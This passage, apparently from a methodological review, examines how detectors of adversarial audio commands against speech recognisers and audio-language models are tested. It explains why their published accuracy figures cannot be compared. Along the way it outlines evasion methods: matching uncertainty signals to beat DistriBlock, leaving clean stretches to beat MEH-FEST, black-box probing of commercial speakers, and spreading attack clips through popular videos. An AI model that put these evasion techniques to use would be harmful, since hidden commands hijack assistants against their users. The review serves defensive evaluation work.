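Yang's team had the right idea for an attack and had even prepared it for several portions at once, but they had not checked that it could succeed with no defense in place. That check would have shown that the attack was too weak to test the detector. According to Pizarro and colleagues, another group also evaded temporal dependency in 2020 by preserving the link between the start of a clip and the whole. The respectable AUCs that temporal dependency achieved in Pizarro's retest therefore apply only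 to attackers who don't know about the detector.

### DistriBlock and its extra filter

DistriBlock looks for signs of uncertainty in the recogniser's probabilities. To attack it, Pizarro's team started with clips that already fooled the recogniser and adjusted them until those signs matched the average for benign speech. Average detection accuracy across seven recognisers fell to 45 per cent for the bell-curve version and 54 per cent for the neural-network version, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best voting version reached 60.5 per cent.

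The resulting clips were much noisier. Their perturbations were on average 13 decibels quieter than the speech, compared with 43 before, and on one Mandarin recogniser the gap was less than 5 decibels. Pizarro's team exploited the extra noise by removing frequencies above 7 kHz, running a noise-reduction program and comparing the transcripts from before and after. Accuracy recovered to between 88 and 97 per cent, depending on the version. The best version still reached 95 per cent when the benign recordings contained background noise.

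This second step is similar to WaveGuard but simpler, and the attacker in the test did not know about it. Pizarro's team tried six settings for their adaptive attack, and all six targeted the recogniser's probabilities. In WaveGuard's test, a filter was the easiest alteration to evade. Pizarro's filter works differently, and an attacker would have to evade both it and DistriBlock, which might be harder. Until someone tests such an attack, the recovered accuracy applies only to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the filter.

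Pizarro's team also argue that an attack on DistriBlock is either quiet enough for DistriBlock to catch or noisy enough for the filter to catch. Their quietest settings support this, with DistriBlock's AUC between 0.85 and 1.00. But an intermediate setting brought the AUC down to 0.47 on the Italian recogniser, with a perturbation 27 decibels quieter than the speech, and to 0.53 on an English one, with a perturbation 24 decibels quieter. These perturbations are about ten decibels quieter than the ones the team used to test the filter, so the filter could be less accurate on them.

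### Two detectors that protect speaker checks

MEH-FEST and FraudWhistler protect systems that recognise speakers, so an attacker tries to pass as the owner and does not need to change the words. Their adaptive tests are still relevant to command detectors, which rely on similar signs.

MEH-FEST measures high-frequency energy in the quietest moment of a clip. Chen, its designer, considered two ways to evade it. One is to make the whole perturbation quieter, but this weakened the attack and left it vulnerable to another of Chen's defences, which adds a little random noise to every clip. The other is to leave one short stretch untouched, so that the quietest moment is as clean as in the original clip. Chen responded by measuring the second-quietest moment, and reports that this separates attacks from benign audio about as well as the original method.

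The attacker's obvious next move is to leave two stretches untouched, which would defeat the second measurement. Chen accepts that the contest continues for as long as each side can learn the other's method. It may eventually end, because an attacker who leaves more of the clip untouched has less room for the perturbation. The important figure would be the number of stretches an attacker can leave untouched before the attack stops working.

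FraudWhistler distorts a clip in several ways and measures how much the speaker-recognition score changes. Wang and colleagues chose the distortions by testing 15 of them against both kinds of attacker. The table gives eight of the results. Each figure is how much more the distortion changed the score of an attack than that of a benign clip. A larger figure means the attack is easier to detect, and a negative one means the attack's score changed less than the benign clip's.

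| Distortion | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adding white noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Compressing and decompressing | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Quantization | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Filtering and resampling failed in the tests by Wang's team, as they had in WaveGuard, and the two methods that rebuild the sound held up again. This agreement is good evidence for rebuilding, since Wang's team attacked a different kind of system with a different program. The team left both methods out of FraudWhistler because rebuilding was too slow. Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram added nearly 300 times the system's normal running time. FraudWhistler instead uses six faster distortions, including added noise, quantization and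 compression.

FraudWhistler's accuracy was 98.7 per cent against static attackers and 84 per cent in the worst case against an adaptive attacker. If both figures are shares of attacks flagged, about 12 times as many attacks get through in the worst case. The reported loss on benign samples was 6.1 per cent, which would mean nearly two false alarms a day for the household with 30 daily commands.

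### How strong the attacker should be

The 13 defences that Tramèr's team defeated had all appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and nearly all of their designers had run adaptive tests. The tools for stronger attacks already existed. Tramèr's team attributed the failures to how the designers had tested, for example by reusing an attack on an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

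Some designers had stopped their test attacks too soon. One of the 13 defences was a group of image classifiers trained to disagree with one another, and its designers reported 48.4 per cent accuracy under attack. Tramèr's team made the attack's steps three times as large, and accuracy fell to 26 per cent. Running the attack for 50 steps instead of 10 lowered accuracy to 20 per cent, and 250 steps lowered it to 10 per cent. Repeating the attack from different starting points, and then adding an attack of another type, reduced accuracy to zero.

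The designers of a detector have little reason to build a strong attack against it, because a failed attack looks like the result they hoped for. The outcome also depends on the attacker's skill. Yang's team and Hussain's team both attacked DeepSpeech through a rounding step, using Common Voice recordings. Yang's perturbation was only 9 decibels quieter than the speech, while Hussain's was 37 decibels quieter, even though the rounding was coarser, and gave the exact command after rounding in 81 per cent of clips. Yang's earlier study, read alone, would have made rounding seem much harder to evade than it is.

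The usual objection to adaptive tests is that no real attacker has complete knowledge and unlimited time. Amazon does not publish its detectors, and an attacker may not know that there is one. The clip also has to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room, which most adaptive tests leave out. Secrecy did help in Yang's experiment, where the attack did far worse when the attacker guessed the wrong portion of the clip. Tramèr's team also notes that attacks made on a copy of a model typically work less than half the time on the original, unless the copy is very similar.

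This reply is reasonable for a closed assistant, but an attacker can still learn from one, because anyone can buy the same smart speaker and see which clips it obeys. Tramèr's team point out that attacks that use only a model's final decisions can match gradient-based ones if they run for long enough. Someone who played one clip every ten seconds could make 8,640 attempts a day. That is slow compared with an attack on a file, and a company might notice thousands of nearly identical commands from one account. Watching for repeated attempts may therefore be as valuable as improving the detector.

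It is realistic to assume that an attacker has complete knowledge of a product built on an open model, because they can download the recogniser or the audio-language model, and often the detector's code as well. They also need to do the work only once if the same clip, placed in a popular video for example, fools every copy of the product.

### What a credible test reports

A credible adaptive test first shows that the attack works. The attack should succeed every time on the unprotected system, and also against the detector when there is no limit on noise. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and the tester has learned little about the detector. The attack should also run until running it longer no longer improves its results. At least one attack should work without the gradient, in case the detector only makes the gradient hard to calculate.

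The main result should be the share of clips that carry the attacker's command and pass the detector, at a threshold the designers fixed beforehand for a stated false positive rate. AUC does not measure this, because it also counts clips that evade the detector but no longer carry a command, and harmless clips that the detector catches. The evaluation should report the share at several noise levels, along with the judgement of real listeners, because a figure in decibels does not show what people would notice over music.

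Testers should also state what the attacker knew about every part of the defence, including any step the designers added after the first attack. DistriBlock's filter and MEH-FEST's second measurement were both added in response to an attack, and each needs to be tested with an attack designed to defeat it.

Publishing the attack code and clips lets other people check the test for mistakes, which was impossible with the first test of temporal dependency. Having outsiders carry out the attacks is better still. Tramèr's team contacted the designers of all 13 defences before publishing, and every team that replied agreed that the new attacks worked.

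## Why accuracy figures from different studies cannot be lined up

A reader who learns that a detector scored 99 per cent will naturally expect it to catch 99 per cent of attacks. That expectation is sound only if:

- future attacks resemble the ones in the test;
- the benign audio resembles what a microphone picks up in a home;
- the researchers attacked a model like the one in the reader's assistant;
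- the attack audio reaches the model in the same way, as a file or through the air;
- the researchers did not choose the detector's settings on the attacks they then tested.

A reader can rank two detectors by their published figures only if the two tests also match each other on all these points, which they seldom do.

### Attacks that were not in the test

Two detectors with similar reported accuracy can perform very differently on a new type of attack. The convolutional network that Samizade's team trained on white-box attacks was about 17 percentage points less accurate on black-box ones. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MVP-Ears, versions with two or three extra recognisers detected at least 99.1 per cent of black-box attacks after training only on white-box ones, and at least 99.8 per cent of white-box attacks after training only on black-box ones.

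The network has to learn what a perturbation looks like, while MVP-Ears only needs the extra recognisers to keep transcribing the original words. If an attack also fools some of those recognisers, MVP-Ears can do far worse than the network. Zeng's team trained one version of MVP-Ears on invented scores for attacks that fool the target recogniser as well as Google's and Amazon's. That detector caught only 10 per cent of invented attacks that fool the target, Google's recogniser and a second version of DeepSpeech.

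Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Zong and colleagues, whose detector tests the neighbourhood of a clip, used 150 targeted attacks, 300 attacks that only garble the transcript, and 450 benign clips. Their overall accuracy on DeepSpeech was 87.4 per cent. Without the garbling attacks, the same detector would have scored 96.8 per cent.

The choice of target phrase also affects measured accuracy. Hussain and colleagues, who designed WaveGuard, gave each clip one of four fixed phrases as its target. If an attack turns a 50-character sentence into "hey google" and the detector's alteration of the audio restores the original sentence, the two transcripts differ by at least 40 characters, so the character error rate is at least 0.8. Pizarro and colleagues gave each clip its own target sentence with as many tokens as the original, which removes most of the difference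 in length and makes the test a little harder for any detector that compares transcripts.

### Benign audio that is not like a home

Most tests of perturbation detectors take their benign clips from LibriSpeech or Common Voice, which are recordings of people reading aloud. People giving orders over the noise of a television or a running tap sound different. Pizarro's team measured part of that difference by adding room echoes and background noise to their test clips. The share of words transcribed wrongly rose from 3.1 to 11.9 per cent for an English recogniser and from 15.7 to 31.7 per cent for an Italian one. Detectors that rely on stable transcripts or confident predictions have weaker evidence in such conditions.

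The attacks and the benign clips should also come from the same collection, or a detector can score well by telling the collections apart. In the MVP-Ears test, all 2,400 benign clips came from LibriSpeech, but Carlini and Wagner supplied 990 of the 2,400 attacks. Hussain's team describe Carlini and Wagner's source recordings as the first 100 test clips of Common Voice. So about two-fifths of the attacks probably started as volunteers' recordings, which recognisers may transcribe less consistently than audiobooks even without a perturbation. The effect is probably small, because MVP-Ears also caught nearly all the attacks made from other recordings. Testing unaltered Common Voice clips would have shown how large it was.

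A detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the test data. Void's error rate, for example, was nearly 40 times higher on a public dataset than on its designers' own recordings.

### A different model

A detector's score also depends on the speech recogniser it is used with. When Pizarro's team retested temporal dependency, its AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack ranged from 0.856 on an Italian recogniser to 0.994 on a Mandarin one. That range is nearly four times the difference between the average AUCs of temporal dependency and DistriBlock.

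Even the columns of a single table can be hard to compare, because both the attack and the recogniser may change between them. Hussain's team tested WaveGuard against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and the masked attack on Google's Lingvo, and concluded that the masked attack is easier to detect. Either the attack or the recogniser could be the reason. Pizarro's team ran both attacks on the same recognisers, and the two were about equally easy to detect with every detector they tried. Those detectors work differently from WaveGuard, so this does not refute the conclusion of Hussain's team, but the recogniser may explain some of the difference.

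None of these results can be assumed to hold for a commercial assistant. The attack clips in the MVP-Ears test target DeepSpeech 0.1.0, so a company that wants to use MVP-Ears would have to make new attacks on its own recogniser and measure the detector's accuracy again.

### Files and loudspeakers

Tests of perturbation detectors nearly always use audio files, while the physical detectors, such as Void and LipRead, were tested on sound recorded through the air and have no results for uploaded files.

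Playing an attack aloud can destroy it or leave it almost intact. Noise reduction stopped every attack on one audio-language model when the sound had been recorded on an iPhone, but most survived noise reduction when the files were used directly. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack that fared much better. After 100 altered sentences were played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones indoors, the recogniser got 78.2 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 7.5 per cent for unaltered speech played and recorded in the same way. This attack only garbles the transcript, which is easier than inserting a command, and the test used three speakers. Still, a test on files cannot show whether an attack will survive being played aloud, or how a detector would score the audio if it does.

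### Settings chosen on the test data

Hussain's team call their 100 recordings the entire test set, so they probably used those same recordings to choose the best strength for each of WaveGuard's alterations, but they set the alarm threshold on separate clips. Choosing the strengths this way may not have raised accuracy much, because the filter, which they did not tune, still reached at least 99.5 per cent accuracy on all three targeted attacks.

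Zeng's team used 960 of their 4,800 clips to compare six ways of measuring how similar two transcripts are, then measured the accuracy of MVP-Ears on all 4,800 with the best one. For the version with three extra recognisers, the six methods each got between 956 and 959 of the 960 clips right, so choosing the best can hardly have inflated the reported accuracy.

Pizarro's team took more care, setting aside 100 further recordings, with separate attacks, to pick the best of DistriBlock's scores for each recogniser. But the same program produced both those attacks and some of the test attacks, so this protects against tuning to particular clips but not to a particular attack.

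### Eight detectors side by side

The table sets out eight detectors from the earlier sections. "Clips" gives attacks first and benign recordings second.

| Detector | Model or device | Attacks | Clips | Benign audio | Delivery | Reported figure | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGuard, mel spectrogram | DeepSpeech, Lingvo | Four kinds of perturbation | 100 per attack; 100 | Common Voice | File | 92–100% accuracy | Yes; a loud perturbation evades it |
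| MVP-Ears | DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | One white-box, one black-box | 2,400; 2,400 | LibriSpeech | File | 99.88% accuracy | Invented scores only |
| Zong and colleagues | DeepSpeech | One targeted, two garbling | 150 per attack; 450 | Clear, misheard and noisy speech | File | 87.4% accuracy | One clip |
| Temporal dependency, retested | Seven recognisers | Carlini and Wagner | 100; 100 per recogniser | Read speech in four languages | File | AUC 0.953 | Yes, by another team; evaded |
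| DistriBlock, bell curve | Seven recognisers | Carlini and Wagner | 100; 100 per recogniser | Read speech in four languages | File | AUC 0.989 | Yes; a noisier clip evades it |
| LipRead | Phones, microphone chips | Ultrasound | 7 hours; 5 hours | Live commands | Air | 97% precision, 98% recall | Yes; 4,000 attempts |
| Void | 12 recording devices | Replays | 244,964; 10,209 | Live commands | Air | 0.3% equal error rate | Hand-edited clips |
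| Attention detector for AudioHijack | Audio-language model | AudioHijack | Not stated | Benign requests | File | 98% precision, 93% recall | Yes; recall fell to 69% |

Only temporal dependency and DistriBlock can be compared directly, because Pizarro's team tested both on the same clips and recognisers, against the same attacks, and with the same measure. DistriBlock did better on average but slightly worse on one Mandarin recogniser. However, Pizarro's team also designed DistriBlock, so they had more reason to get the best out of their own detector than out of a competitor's.

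The WaveGuard and MVP-Ears teams both used Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and both report accuracy, but they tested on very different numbers of clips. WaveGuard scored 100 per cent on that attack, with 200 clips, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. MVP-Ears scored 99.88 per cent, with six mistakes on 4,800 clips, which puts its error rate below about 0.25 per cent if the clips are independent. The lower accuracy figure is therefore the stronger result, although MVP-Ears had the advantage of training on the attacks it was to detect.

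LipRead and Void both deal with sound in a room, but their main accuracy figures are for different attacks. Void also includes a test on ultrasound, but without a matching false positive rate, so readers cannot tell which detector is better even on ultrasound.

### What happens to attacks that failed

An attack clip can fail before any detector examines it if the recogniser does not output the attacker's words. Researchers treat such clips differently, which changes the detection rate.

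A detection rate depends on whether failed attacks are counted. Zeng's team checked that all 2,400 of their attacks fooled the target recogniser. Zong's team also tested only on attacks that worked, as their success rates show. Their single-step garbling attack worked 28.79 per cent of the time on DeepSpeech, so 150 successes correspond to 521 attempts. The detector flagged 86 of the 150, or 57.3 per cent. Another team could have counted every failed attempt as stopped and reported 87.7 per cent from the same data, because only 64 of the 521 attempts both worked and escaped the detector.

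Hussain's team define an adversarial clip as one that changes the transcript by more than a set amount, so a clip can qualify without producing the attacker's phrase. Their attack for simulated rooms produced that phrase in only 47 of 100 clips, yet detection with four of the five alterations was 100 per cent accurate. Their main text does not say that they left out the other 53 clips, and the accuracy figures suggest that they kept them. All the figures in that test are multiples of half a percentage point, as 100 attacks and 100 benign clips would give. The fifth alteration, quantization, scored 95 per cent. With 47 attacks and 100 benign clips, the nearest possible result is 95.2 per cent, which the team would probably have printed in full, since they give a decimal place elsewhere.

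Failed attacks were therefore very probably counted as detections. Where the accuracy is 100 per cent, the detection rate stays the same, because the 47 working attacks must all have been caught too, but it rests on less evidence. Catching 47 out of 47 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent, twice the limit for 100 out of 100. The uncertainty is larger for quantization, whose 95 per cent accuracy means ten mistakes. If all ten were working attacks that got through, it caught only 37 of 47, or 79 per cent. If they were all false alarms or missed failed attacks, it caught every working attack.

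Counting failed attacks can also make a detector look worse. Pizarro's team included every clip from a black-box garbling attack, although the attack left the transcripts of 4% to 23% of the clips unchanged. A detector that passes such a clip has let nothing harmful through, but the test counts it as a miss. This may partly explain why temporal dependency and noise flooding did little better than chance on that attack.

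The clips in a study may also come from a much smaller number of separate recordings. Carlini and Wagner had made ten attacks from each of 100 recordings, so the 990 clips they gave Zeng's team presumably come from about 100 sentences. Zeng's team divided all their clips into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Unless they kept all versions of each sentence in one part, versions of the same sentence appeared in both the training and test data.

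The tests are small and use short clips largely because attacks take so long to compute. Zeng's team needed 18 minutes of computing for each white-box attack and 90 for each black-box one, so their 600 black-box clips took about 900 hours. Pizarro's team used recordings of up to five seconds because a longer one can take an hour. Computing times may be falling, since the 2026 attack that still worked when played through a loudspeaker takes about ten seconds per clip on one graphics card, though it only garbles the transcription, which is easier.

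### When another team repeats the test

Few teams have run somebody else's detector, and the results range from close agreement to complete failure. The table gives four cases.

| Detector | Designers' result | Other team's result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency | AUC 0.930 on LibriSpeech | AUC 0.953 on average | Seven newer recognisers, four languages |
| Temporal dependency, random portions | AUC 0.785 under adaptive attack | Every attack evaded it | A better adaptive attack |
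| Noise flooding | 91.8% precision, 93.5% recall | AUC 0.594 | Whole sentences instead of one-word commands |
| WaveGuard | AUC of at least 0.99 on Carlini and Wagner's attack | AUC below 0.6 | An audio-language model, a new attack and a different score |

In the first row, Pizarro's team tested temporal dependency with other recognisers and other attack code, and got AUCs of 0.970, 0.910 and 0.977 on three English recognisers, close to the original. A reader can therefore trust the original figure for ordinary targeted attacks, but not for adaptive ones.

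The precision and recall originally reported for noise flooding imply an AUC of at least 0.86. Pizarro's team tested it against the same attack and got a much lower AUC, probably because the attack changes all of a one-word command but only part of a full sentence. The original figure may be correct, but it comes from a one-word command task that no modern assistant performs.

The last row changes three things at once, so it does not show which one defeated WaveGuard. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also uses WaveGuard for a different purpose. It cleans up audio with WaveGuard before passing it to Whisper, then measures how many words Whisper gets wrong. On English speech, this word error rate ranged from 7.6 to 57.0 per cent across six attacks, and was 6.8 per cent with no attack. A reader who found "WaveGuard, 57 per cent" in a later survey could easily mistake that for a detection rate.

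### How reviews repeat the figures

The reviews covered here mostly copy the headline figures without warning readers that the tests are incompatible. Li and colleagues summarise defences for speaker recognition in a table with a single column headed "Success", which gives 99.84 per cent for the microphone-array detector by Meng and colleagues and 91.30 per cent for Void. Void's figure appears to be 100 minus 8.7, the equal error rate it reached on the public set with the help of another model. Meng's figure comes from the designers' own recordings. The same subtraction for Void on its own designers' recordings would give 99.7 per cent, so the apparent gap of eight points is mostly due to the different sets of recordings.

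The same column lists 97.2 per cent for WearID, a system that compares a smart speaker's recording with vibrations picked up by a smartwatch. This figure is the share of fraudulent commands that WearID recognised. The table has no column for test data or false alarms. Li's chapter on open problems covers each type of attack, noting for example that black-box attacks have received less study, but does not mention that the studies used different data and measures. The survey of mission-critical speech systems has a similar weakness in its account of the convolutional network.

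Teams that build detectors have criticised each other's testing more than reviewers have. Hussain's team wrote in 2021 that many defences for speech recognisers had not been thoroughly tested against adaptive attacks. Pizarro's team point out that noise flooding had been tested against only one attack, and temporal dependency only on English speech.

### What a shared test achieves

The ASVspoof contests partly solve this problem for fake-voice detection by giving every team the same recordings, the same division into training and test clips, and the same scoring formula. This let Void's designers compare it directly with the winner of the 2017 contest. The test clips also include attacks that are missing from the training data. Li's team report that a detector by Zhao and colleagues had an equal error rate of 0.01 per cent on the known attacks of the 2015 contest and 0.20 per cent on the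 unknown ones. Both rates are very low, but the twentyfold difference would not have shown up if Zhao's team had tested the detector on their own attacks instead.

Even a shared test such as ASVspoof covers only part of the problem. Entries have to decide whether a voice is genuine, so the contests do not measure whether an assistant would obey a clip, and mangled commands and instructions hidden in songs are outside their scope. The attacks are also fixed before teams submit their detectors. The fifth contest includes adversarial audio, but nobody designs a new attack against each entry, as an adaptive test requires. Once the recordings and answers are public, later teams can keep adjusting a detector until it does well on them. The scoring formula also uses an attack rate far higher than an assistant is likely to face.

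As of October 2026 there appears to be no equivalent contest or standard benchmark for hidden commands, though some parts of one exist. Zeng's team published their code, models and clips in 2019. Pizarro's team made their attacks with a public collection of attack programs and released their own code. At least two teams have used Carlini and Wagner's 100 Common Voice recordings. But the team behind the 2026 attack on Whisper still had to assemble their own comparison of six attacks and eight defences.

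They also had to make the attacks equally strong, a problem any benchmark would have to solve. Some of the attacks add noise to the whole clip, one puts a short sound in front of it, and their own attack rebuilds the speech, so a limit in decibels would mean something different for each. Instead, they ran three programs that rate speech quality and discarded any version of an attack that scored below 2.5 on any of them. From the rest, they chose the version that did the most damage to a recogniser on a separate set of clips. This is reasonable, though people may notice things the ratings don't reflect.

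### What to look for in a new claim

A reader who comes across a new detection figure can check most of the problems above by looking for these items in the paper:

- The attacks, by name, and whether the detector trained on any of them. A result on an attack from a different program is worth more than a higher one on a familiar attack.
- The number of attack clips that worked before the detector ran, and what the researchers did with the rest.
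- The number of different recordings and speakers behind the clips. A thousand attacks on 100 sentences are closer to 100 independent tests than to 1,000.
- The source of the benign audio. It should be the same as the source of the attacks, and include short commands, background noise and a range of accents.
- The recogniser or audio-language model, with its version, and results on at least one other.
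- Whether the sound went through a loudspeaker and a microphone. If it did, the paper should give the distance and the devices.
- The share of attacks caught at a stated, low false positive rate, with a threshold that the researchers set beforehand on other clips. Accuracy or AUC alone is not enough.
- An adaptive test, with the loudness that the attacker needed and evidence that the attack works when there is no detector.
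- Public code and clips, and a repeat of the test by people who did not design the detector.

Few papers in this field would satisfy the whole list. If a paper is missing an item, its accuracy figure may still be right for the clips the researchers used, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two detectors.
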